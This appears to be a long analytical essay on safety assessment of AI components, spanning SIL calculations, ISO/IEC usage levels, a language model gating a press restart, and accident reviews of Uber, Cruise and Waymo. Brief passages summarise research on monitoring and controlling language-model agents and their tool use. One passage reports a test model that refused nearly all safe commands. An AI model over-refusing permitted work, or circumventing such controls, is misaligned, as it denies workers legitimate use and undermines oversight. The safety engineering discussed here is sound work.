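Suppose that 100 "left" samples have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and that the threshold is 2. With these estimates alone, $\alpha$ is 0.023, which is within the allowance of 0.025. But the true mean may lie closer to the threshold and the true spread may be larger. The cautious values are the upper confidence bounds:

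$$m_L=0+\frac{2.276}{\sqrt{100}}=0.228,\qquad \sigma_L=\sqrt{\frac{99}{70.2}}=1.188$$

Here 2.276 and 70.2 come from the t and chi-squared distributions for 99 degrees of freedom. The result is

$$\alpha=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0.228}{1.188}\right)=0.068,\qquad \alpha+2\gamma=0.093$$

The classifier's total is nearly twice its budget, although it appeared to comply under the simple estimate. This calculation uses the upper bound on the "left" mean, as Braband and Schäbe specify in their text, but the signs in their printed formulas give the lower bound. With those signs, the total would be 0.055, which is still too high.

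The engineers have two remedies. One is to raise the threshold to about 2.56, which brings the total down to 0.05 but makes the classifier label more "right" objects "left". If the "right" objects had a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, the share of them mislabelled would rise from 2.3 to 7.4 per cent. If "left" meant that a person was in the lane, the vehicle would make more unnecessary stops.

They can also collect more data. With the threshold at 2 and the same division of the budget, they would need about 18,000 "left" samples. If they reduced $\gamma$ to 0.0015 and left more of the budget for $\alpha$, about 450 would be enough. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends heavily on how they divide the budget, a choice unrelated to how the classifier works.

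At SIL 4 the calculation depends entirely on the shape of the curve. The classifier's half of the allowance is 0.00005. With 100 samples and the budget divided in the same proportions, the threshold would have to be about 6.1. The largest of 100 measurements from such a curve seldom exceeds 3.5, so the sample contains no information about the curve near the threshold. If large values are slightly more common than in a bell curve, the calculated probability could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

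Braband and Schäbe called the example academic because it takes the bell curves for granted. They also acknowledged that adding $\gamma$ to an error probability requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which the engineers start from a suitable prior belief about the unknown values.

A neural network doesn't need the bell curves, but without them engineers can no longer use the simple calculation. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can match any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a particular set of examples will find them.

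Braband and Schäbe set their readers a small problem. The readers are given points on a plane, already sorted into two groups, and told only that the decision is safety-related. They may use any classification method, including a neural network, but must state practically checkable assumptions under which they could give a safety argument that an accepted standard would allow. Braband and Schäbe argued that if nobody could do this even in two dimensions, at least some classes of AI algorithm would be unusable for safety-related work.

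### A simple system that checks the learned one

Braband and Schäbe give two ways to avoid such an assessment. One is to use AI only where it needs no SIL. The other is to assign the SIL to a sufficiently simple conventional system that blocks the AI's dangerous decisions, as in CLEARSY's railway design.

In the yard, a trained camera could control the vehicle's speed and slow it when a worker seems about to step into the lane. A conventional laser scanner would measure the distance $d$ to the nearest object ahead, and a short program would enforce the limit

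$$v\le\sqrt{2ad}$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² may travel at 6 m/s when the nearest object is 9 metres away, and at 4 m/s when it is 4 metres away. If the camera asks for more, the program overrules it. The scanner, the program and the brakes together have to meet the target of one failure in 500 demands, and an assessor can judge them by existing methods.

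The camera may still be worth its price, because a vehicle that slows early brakes hard less often and loses less time. The camera may also make the yard safer, but the owner cannot count this towards the required factor of 500, so the scanner has to provide the whole factor.

This arrangement works only if the checker's task is easier than the learned component's. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write a rule for recognising a person, which means nobody can write a conventional checker that recognises people either. The scanner avoids the problem by stopping for any object, including an empty plastic bag. This is tolerable in a yard, but a car that braked hard for every bag on a motorway would endanger the people behind it.

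ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it only imitates the limiter, and the developers then gain nothing from it. More refined limits account for motion. The speed rule above is a basic example, because it intervenes while the vehicle can still stop. For more complex machines, control engineers calculate a region of safe states that the system can always stay within, and let the conventional controller take over near the edge.

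The checker also needs a safe state to fall back on. A yard vehicle can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its backup has to be a second controller that can fly the aircraft. Like the yard's warning horn, this controller must also have a source of information that does not fail when the learned component does.

Developers could use a second neural network instead, but the risk then depends on how often both detectors miss the same person. If each misses 4.5 per cent of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person about once in 500 entries, and about 65 failure-free trials of each would seem to be enough. But if one detector misses 10 per cent of the people the other misses, they fail together about once in 220 entries, more than twice the permitted rate. ISO/IEC recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to make shared errors less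 likely, but the owner still needs evidence about how often both detectors fail together, and separate trials do not provide it.

### ISO/IEC's classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC takes a middle position, where the answer depends on the technology and on what the AI does. Its technical report combines the three technology classes with usage levels, which the following examples from the yard might illustrate.

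| Usage level | What the AI does | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A camera that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside such a system without making its decisions | A model that diagnoses a weakening light beam |
| B1 | Helps only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the stopping program |
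| B2 | Helps only in development, where the function makes no automatic decisions | A tool that helps write a warning display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A scheduler that changes how often people meet the vehicle |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A program that counts containers on its own computer |

For levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC applies existing risk reduction concepts to class I, calls for an appropriate set of further requirements for class II, and offers no adequate set for class III. For all these levels, it assumes that training ends before the system enters service. At level D, the existing concepts are enough for every class, and the AI may continue learning during operation.

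Without the scanner, the trained camera is at usage level A1. If the scanner, a conventional checker, carries the safety function, the camera moves to level C because it still affects how often the scanner has to act. ISO/IEC suggests such a redesign when engineers cannot construct reliable tests for a learned component. Requirements still apply at level C, however, and there are no known adequate methods for a class III component at that level. The owner would need to show that the separation was strong enough for level D, or that the scanner can handle whatever the camera does.

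Classes II and III differ only in whether engineers can identify adequate additional methods, and sceptics and their opponents disagree about whether they can do so for deep neural networks. ISO/IEC's view that deep learning is likely to fall into one of these two classes does not settle that disagreement. The scheme is most useful for dividing a system into parts, so that an assessor can treat the code library as class I and concentrate on the model.

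Ladkin also objected that ISO/IEC's considerations do not automatically apply to AI that acts as a controller. ISO/IEC describes AI as a model containing knowledge and a conventional algorithm that draws conclusions from it, for instance by making a prediction. In NASA's experimental NF-15B fighter aircraft, however, an adaptive neural network helped generate the commands to the control surfaces. The learned part of such a system is itself a controller, rather than a model that a conventional program consults. A network that continued learning in flight would also fit none of the usage levels, and certainly not level D.

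The report has no binding requirements, but it may still influence approvals. In slides from October 2024, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) expected certification bodies to treat technical reports and specifications as required in practice. The slides also showed a path from this report to the planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, and then to a European harmonised standard that manufacturers could use to show compliance with the law.

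### Integrity levels made for AI

Some researchers want to adapt the SIL itself. Klüver and colleagues describe a proposal by Diemert and colleagues for an "AI-SIL". Analysts divide a function into conventional and AI-based parts. They rate the AI part by how complex its input is and how non-deterministic its output is. They then combine these ratings with the SIL from the hazard analysis to set a level of rigour for the development work.

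For example, a model that reads one temperature and a camera network that reads a million pixels might both support a SIL 2 function. The ordinary SIL is the same for both. The AI-SIL would normally set stricter requirements for the network, which is reasonable because engineers can test the temperature model over its whole range but can't test the network on every possible image.

Klüver and colleagues developed a tool for machinery. A developer enters how fully a system meets each requirement on a list, and a small, explainable neural network compares the entries with a reference profile for each SIL. The tool then indicates the SIL that the system could achieve and shows which requirements influenced the result. The reference profiles come from the literature, discussions and the researchers' expertise, not from failure records.

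A critic could reply that such schemes relabel the problem. An AI-SIL specifies how much work developers must do, but nobody has shown that this work produces a detector that misses fewer than one person in 500. Braband and Schäbe raised a related objection to $\lambda_{AI}$, a measure proposed by Putzer and intended to resemble a hazard rate. They found no concise definition of it, and without one an assessor cannot tell what observation would show that a component exceeds its limit.

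Conventional software has the same weakness, as defenders can point out, since nobody measures a failure rate for its code either. But engineers have used the measures in IEC 61508 for decades and understand how reviews and branch tests find mistakes. IET found no comparable consensus on good practice for AI. The new levels could still help a company plan its work and compare projects. Before a level could be used as evidence that a target has been met, researchers would have to build components to several of the levels and count how often they fail.

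## The view that a general-purpose model has no function to analyse

The container yard's analysts could set a target for the camera because they knew its task, the vehicle it would stop and the people who used the lane. A company that trains a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, usually knows none of this when training ends. One customer may use the model to draft letters and another to control a machine. A black-box analysis needs a boundary, a function and an operational domain (the conditions in which the system should work). Critics object that a general-purpose model has none of these until someone deploys it, so there is no target for it to meet.

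The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that safety is hard to assure partly because people use these systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, adds that open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. A HAZOP team can't say how an output deviates if nobody has decided what it should have been.

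### What Khlaaf keeps and what she thinks fails

Khlaaf made this objection early, in a paper that the security company Trail of Bits published in March 2023. The paper appeared on a preprint server in June 2026, but its examples date from the original publication and include GPT-3 and Bard. She argued that nobody could evaluate the risk of general models as such, because they had too many possible applications. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

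She still wanted engineers to do hazard analysis, but separately for each application, starting from a description of the operational domain. This description covers the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Analysts work through combinations of these to find hazards. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data represent some groups poorly.

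| Step | Her position |
|---|---|
| Describe the conditions of use | Keep, for one application at a time |
| Identify hazards | Keep, at the level of the whole system |
| Combine severity and likelihood into a risk index | Keep, although estimating the likelihood is an open problem |
| Determine the tolerable risk of a hazardous event | Difficult, because nobody can quantify novel, unpredictable failures |
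| Turn mitigations into safety requirements and recalculate the index | Keep, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains |
| Analyse component failures with hardware methods such as fault trees | Reject, because these methods assume random failures |
| Build to a SIL with rigorous software techniques | Not enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns |

The last two rows concern design and verification, so a defender of black-box analysis can accept them. The difficulty with tolerable risk is more serious, but her reason for it is weak. The yard's owner chose a limit without knowing how the camera fails, and unpredictable failures only make it harder to show that a system meets the limit. Her conclusion is more convincing for harms such as biased text, for which there are no mortality statistics or accepted limits to start from.

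The difficulty with likelihood does not affect the target for a model that performs the safety function. But if the model drives the machine and so creates the danger, analysts need some estimate of how often the model goes wrong.

### Capability thresholds and risk

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same difficulty for the most capable general-purpose models, listing unresolved problems at each stage of risk management and deliberately proposing no solutions. Established industries set limits on harm in a specific context. American aviation, for example, allows no more than one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing in a billion flight hours. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger precautions.

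A capability test might show that a model can write working code for a machine controller, but not how often the machine will hit someone. Ziosi and colleagues stress that such tests cannot express risk on their own, and found little guidance on how to combine test results with other evidence. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a result, and later users may give the model better tools than the testers did. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that methods such as HAZOP are hard to apply to general-purpose models, because engineers developed them for bounded, deterministic systems.

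Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with a competitor's. The GAMAB principle allows such comparisons, but if the baseline changes with every release, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing.

Much of this difficulty comes from assessing a model before anyone has chosen a machine for it. An engineer who has chosen a press can find out, without a capability score, how often people reach into it.

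### Analyses that began by choosing a task

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA, the method based on control diagrams, to three AI systems. The first was a linear regression model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian program that learns to set insulin doses. In the third, artists used text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos. The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

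The researchers had the most trouble drawing the boundary for the image generator, because they found "use of the demo" too vague to establish whether anyone inside the boundary could control a given hazard. They therefore drew the boundary around producing and publishing one specific output, such as a storyboard. The artist's prompt, the filters that block harmful content and the decision to publish could then all serve as controls.

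Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI systems with some adaptation. For example, a sepsis alarm advises a doctor who is free to ignore it, but effectively controls her decision if the hospital requires her to follow it. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The study therefore shows that an analyst can follow the steps, but not how many hazards the method misses.

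Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed an AI company whose researchers give coding tasks and experiments to a language-model agent, a model that plans its own steps and uses software tools. The scenario came from an existing outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius drew the boundary around the company, leaving the internet outside, and concentrated on the loss of the company's intellectual property. His control diagram connected the researchers, the agent, the people and programs that check its work, and the teams responsible for the deployment.

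Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of safety cases. He also recommended that companies pilot STPA and compare the results with those of their current techniques. Until they do, it is hard to know how much STPA adds.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also starts from a stated job, applying STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis. Its controllers include the model, a validation layer and the on-call engineer. All these analyses support Khlaaf in one respect, because the analysts had to decide what the model was for before they could begin. They also support her opponents, because the analysts could then draw a boundary and list hazards.

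### A language model that decides whether a press may restart

A defender of black-box analysis can reply that a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a model. In another invented example, a factory press sometimes jams. After clearing a jam, a worker types a request to restart the press. A language model reads the request and the sensor values, and outputs "allow" or "deny". The hazardous event is the press starting while someone is reaching into it, and the safety function is to prevent this.

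Suppose that workers request 2,000 restarts a year, that someone is still reaching into the press at one request in 10,000, and that one such restart in ten is fatal. If the owner's limit is 0.0001 deaths a year, the calculation is

$$2{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}=0.02,\qquad \frac{0.02}{0.0001}=200,\qquad \text{PFD}\le\frac{1}{200}=0.005$$

The function has to prevent a restart about once in five years, so the low-demand bands apply and the target is SIL 2. As in the yard, a light curtain would get the same target, and the model's other abilities, such as translating contracts, do not affect it.

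The HAZOP guide words work on this function too.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | "Allow" when someone is reaching in | The press crushes the person |
| Reverse | "Deny" when the press is empty | Production stops, and workers look for a way round the model |
| No | No answer | The press stays still, if its controller treats silence as "deny" |
| Late | "Allow" arrives 20 seconds after the sensor reading | Someone may have reached in meanwhile |
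| Other than | An answer that is neither "allow" nor "deny" | The result depends on how the controller reads it |

Engineers can build the press controller so that it accepts only a valid "allow" from the model, treats everything else as "deny" and cancels each permission after a second or two. The press then receives one of two values, whatever text the model produces. Engineers have to enforce this limit in the wiring and software, because instructing the model to decide only about restarts does not prevent it from doing anything else.

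The analysis also has to cover what the screen shows. If the model explains its decisions to the workers, it might correctly deny a restart but wrongly add that it is safe to reach in. Its text is therefore a safety-related output, and nobody can list every sentence it might produce. Limiting the screen to a few fixed messages would solve this.

### What the model needs to know

In a similar test, described in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four language models to allow or deny commands to industrial machines in 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. The cases included 15 pairs in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, a machine may run at 100 revolutions per minute if its light curtain is clear, but not if something interrupts the beam. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules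 themselves, and sent no commands to real or simulated equipment.

No model could reliably tell the paired cases apart without the machine state, even when given the rules. A model that receives only the command and allows it with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ in the safe case and $1-q$ in the unsafe one, so it averages one correct answer per pair, however capable it is. Analysts can find this functional insufficiency without looking inside the model, by checking what information it receives.

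Adding the machine state helped three of the four models. The error counts below follow from the accuracies and denial rates that Taukoor and colleagues report. Each answer is the one the model gave most often in five attempts.

| Model, with rules and machine state | Unsafe commands allowed (of 33) | Safe commands denied (of 17) | Pairs fully correct (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 2 | 4 |
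| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The best model allowed one unsafe command in 33, or 3 per cent, which is six times the rate permitted for the press. One error is too little evidence to reject the model, since a model exactly at the limit would have about a 15 per cent chance of making at least one such error in 33 trials. Showing that the model meets the limit would take about 600 representative trials without a dangerous error. All four models are small enough to run on local computers, and larger ones might do better.

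Llama 3.1 8B also allowed only one unsafe command, but it refused nearly everything. Workers would probably soon try to bypass it, but a target for dangerous failures alone would not distinguish it from the best model. The analysts would also need to set a limit on unnecessary refusals.

Taukoor and colleagues also ran a conventional program that applied the rules directly. It got all 50 cases right, but this was not an independent test because the same rules had defined the right answers. The result still raises the question of whether this role needs a language model. If engineers can write down the rule for a restart, an ordinary program can apply it and an assessor can check that program by existing methods.

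The language model could then do other work, such as turning the text of a machinery safety standard into formal conditions on quantities like speed and braking distance, as described in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026). If it does this during development, engineers can check the conditions before the machine runs.

The case for giving the model the restart decision would be stronger if safety depended on written information, such as a worker's note that a colleague is behind the press, out of the sensors' view. The operational domain would then include every way of writing that note, with spelling mistakes and in several languages. The analysts could still set the target of 0.005, but they could not list all the inputs, and they would struggle to choose representative tests, as the yard's owner did with rain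 jackets and dusk.

### When the model can also call tools

Suppose the factory gives the model five tools, to read the sensors, read the maintenance log, reset a fault, change the speed and send a message to a worker. There are 19,530 possible sequences of one to six calls, even before counting the different speeds and messages, which is too many for a HAZOP team to discuss.

Tool calls that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. The model might reset the light curtain's fault record to clear an old alarm, then read the record, find no fault and allow a restart even though the curtain is broken. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts is supposed to read the calendar, change events and send emails. It moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then discloses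 the reason in an email to a colleague.

Doshi and colleagues consider general-purpose agents too broad for precise safety requirements and prefer agents with a single task. They adapt the steps of STPA to derive rules about where data may go and which tool calls must follow others. A separate program would intercept every call and enforce the rules, so that safety would not depend on the model following them. They tested the idea in a formal model. An automatic checker searched all sequences up to a fixed length and found no violations with the rules in force. They had not yet built the enforcement program, and the guarantee depends on the tools and data being labelled correctly.

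For the press, effects are easier to list than the sequences of calls that lead to them, much as Warg and colleagues listed types of collision without listing their causes. If a conventional interlock blocks every start unless the light curtain is clear and working, the analysts need not consider the order of the model's calls. They must still ensure that none of the model's tools can alter the interlock's inputs, which means removing its ability to reset the curtain's faults. They must also restrict the model's messages, since a worker might act on a false one.

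Analysts cannot close the list in this way if the model can write and run its own programs or connect to new tools. They no longer have a fixed boundary, because the possible effects then depend on everything the model can reach over the factory's network. Doshi and colleagues accept that safety-critical settings may call for very limited autonomy or for excluding agents altogether. Little is lost by excluding them from a press, because a light curtain and a restart button outside the danger zone can do the job.

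## Do accidents reveal hazards that an outside analysis misses?

The factory press and the container yard are invented examples, so they contain only the hazards that someone thought to include. Real accidents are a harder test of black-box analysis. For each accident, it helps to ask whether analysts could have named the hazardous event without knowing the system's internals, whether the cause could be seen only by examining those internals, and in which phase of the safety work the problem should have been caught.

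Black-box analysis fails outright only if nobody outside could have named the event, since it leaves causes to later phases.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

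| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
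| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
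| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds from 44 mph. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving sideways. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

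The engineers had also restricted emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second. During that second, the system could check the danger again or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

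Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented this collision. The software limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the wait, raised that limit to 20 m/s³ and made the software keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

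Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

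If the operator had missed every emergency that began while she was looking down and dealt with all the others, she would have reduced the risk by a factor of only about three. Although Uber seldom checked the videos, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, which gave it reason to doubt its operators' attention. It nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017.

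Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. The two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard car avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

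Analysts could have identified this hazardous event without seeing the software. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported meeting people crossing outside crosswalks, and they had trained for such crossings with motorised dummies. The NTSB described these crossings as a risk that Uber should have anticipated. The people who trained the operators therefore knew about the hazard, but the software made no allowance for it.

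The discarded tracking history was visible only from inside the software, although a track test with someone pushing a bicycle might have revealed its effect. Designers and testers should have caught it. The reliance on one operator and the loss of Volvo's automatic braking were mistakes in allocating risk reduction among safety measures, and analysts could have found both without examining the software. Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, so the crash is better evidence of the effects of neglecting risk analysis than of what a competent analysis would miss.

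The crash exposes a weakness in the car industry's standard method. The driving system reported no faults on that trip, and it withheld braking as its designers intended. Analysts who considered only malfunctions, as ISO 26262 requires, could have overlooked this functional insufficiency.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to the technical investigation, as reported by Smart Cities Dive. It then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

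Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent also concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

The errors that caused the dragging came after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. As a result, the taxi drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

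Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But Fowler's equation also includes the risk that a protective function can add when it acts wrongly. In this accident, the attempt to pull over injured someone who was already under the car.

A HAZOP team could have found this danger by treating "leave the lane after a collision" as a function. Applying the guide word "early" gives "the car moves before everyone is clear of it", much like the yard vehicle setting off before its loaders have finished. The team could then have required the car to stay still until it had confirmed that nobody was underneath or touching it. They could have done this without knowing how the sensors work, though the designers might then have discovered that their sensors could not confirm it.

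The right guide word is easy to find after an accident, but analysts who trace events only as far as "the car hits a pedestrian" would have no prompt to ask what the car does next. The accident budgets proposed by Warg and colleagues could have the same gap. If engineers classify collisions only by who is involved and the speed of impact, this accident counts as a pedestrian collision at about 30 km/h, whether or not the car then drags the person.

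It is unclear whether Cruise had listed moving off with a person under the car as a hazard. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the accident using reports Cruise commissioned, but the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. The hazard analysis failed if it omitted this event; otherwise, the fault lay in design or testing. In either case, the errors about the woman's position were internal causes.

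California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Such an omission can also affect other companies' safety work, because hazard analysts rely partly on accident records.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026

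Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Waymo's driverless taxis were doing this. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and drove on while the bus was still loading.

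The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, traced the cause in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

An analyst without access to Waymo's software could list the hazard "the car passes a school bus that is loading children", since the traffic law already describes it. The analyst could also have noticed that two of the car's functions, staying stopped for a school bus and not obstructing one, might conflict, because both are visible from outside. But the analyst could not have seen that a new prediction method would trigger the conflict. Waymo's checks on the modified software should have caught that before release.

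The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the account is preliminary.

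Here the car had stopped correctly, and a remote assistant then gave it a false answer. The HAZOP guide word "reverse", applied to the assistant's answer, gives this deviation. An STPA control diagram would also have included the assistant. Without a published explanation for the wrong answer, it is hard to say which phase failed, but the decision to let one remote answer release the car belongs to the allocation of protective measures.

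The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, called a recall query, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents found in the first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The cause named in the recall therefore cannot explain every incident, unless the update failed to remove it. The update may still have had an effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was finished, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and the new investigation.

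The recall query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The same article reports that a car in Austin stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo also argues its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. This is plausible, given the five other vehicles that passed the bus in January. A GAMAB comparison with human drivers might therefore favour Waymo, but the law does not set an acceptable rate for passing a bus while children are boarding.

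After documenting 19 incidents, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses collect and drop off children, as NHTSA noted in a message asking whether the company would comply. This restriction reduces exposure whether the fault lies in prediction, in camera detection of the bus's lights or in a remote assistant's answer, so analysts can specify it before anyone has found the cause.

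### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could outsiders have named the event? | Where was the cause? | Which phase should have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, and operators trained for it | In the tracking and braking software, and in the reliance on one operator | Allocation, design and testing |
| San Francisco | Yes, but it is unclear whether Cruise did | In the software that located the woman, the impact and the car | Hazard analysis if the event was not listed, otherwise design or testing |
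| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, because traffic law describes it | In a new prediction method that triggered a conflict between two functions | Modification |
| School bus, January 2026 | Yes | At least partly in a remote assistant's wrong answer | Probably allocation, but the investigation is still open |

San Francisco is the only case in which the hazard may have been missing from the list. In the Tempe and school bus cases, the companies already knew about the dangerous situation but handled it badly. Uber trained its operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Waymo's cars already stopped for school buses.

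An outside analysis is not meant to find causes such as the discarded tracking history, the misjudged point of impact and the new prediction method. Several important causes came from rules that engineers chose, such as suppressing braking for a second, and a conventional program could have contained the same rules.

These cases support Braband and Schäbe's view that hazards come from the equipment and its surroundings. The hazardous events follow from streets, pedestrians and traffic law, so a neural network that is difficult to interpret does not make them harder to identify. The cases also support the car engineers' call for a wider analysis, since the dangers included a system that braked as designed, a protective manoeuvre that caused harm and two reasonable functions that conflicted.

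However, outsiders could easily have named the event in terms too broad to be useful. "The car hits a person" covers Tempe and the first impact in San Francisco, but an engineer can't work out from it what to build. The event has to be specific enough to lead to a requirement, such as braking for someone who crosses between junctions or staying still while someone is under the car. General knowledge of how automated cars fail helps analysts choose these details.

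### What four cases cannot show about frequency

Outsiders could have named every event involved in the four cases. Even if the cases were a random sample of independent incidents, up to 53 per cent of all such incidents could still involve an event that outsiders could not have named, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample is also not random, since all four cases involve road vehicles in American cities, two come from the same company, and each attracted enough attention for investigators to publish an account of it.

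Accident reports also leave out the successes of hazard analysis. If a team identifies a hazard and the designers remove it, there is usually no accident and no public report. A collection of accident reports therefore overrepresents hazards that companies missed or handled badly, and it cannot be used to estimate what share of all hazards the analysts found.

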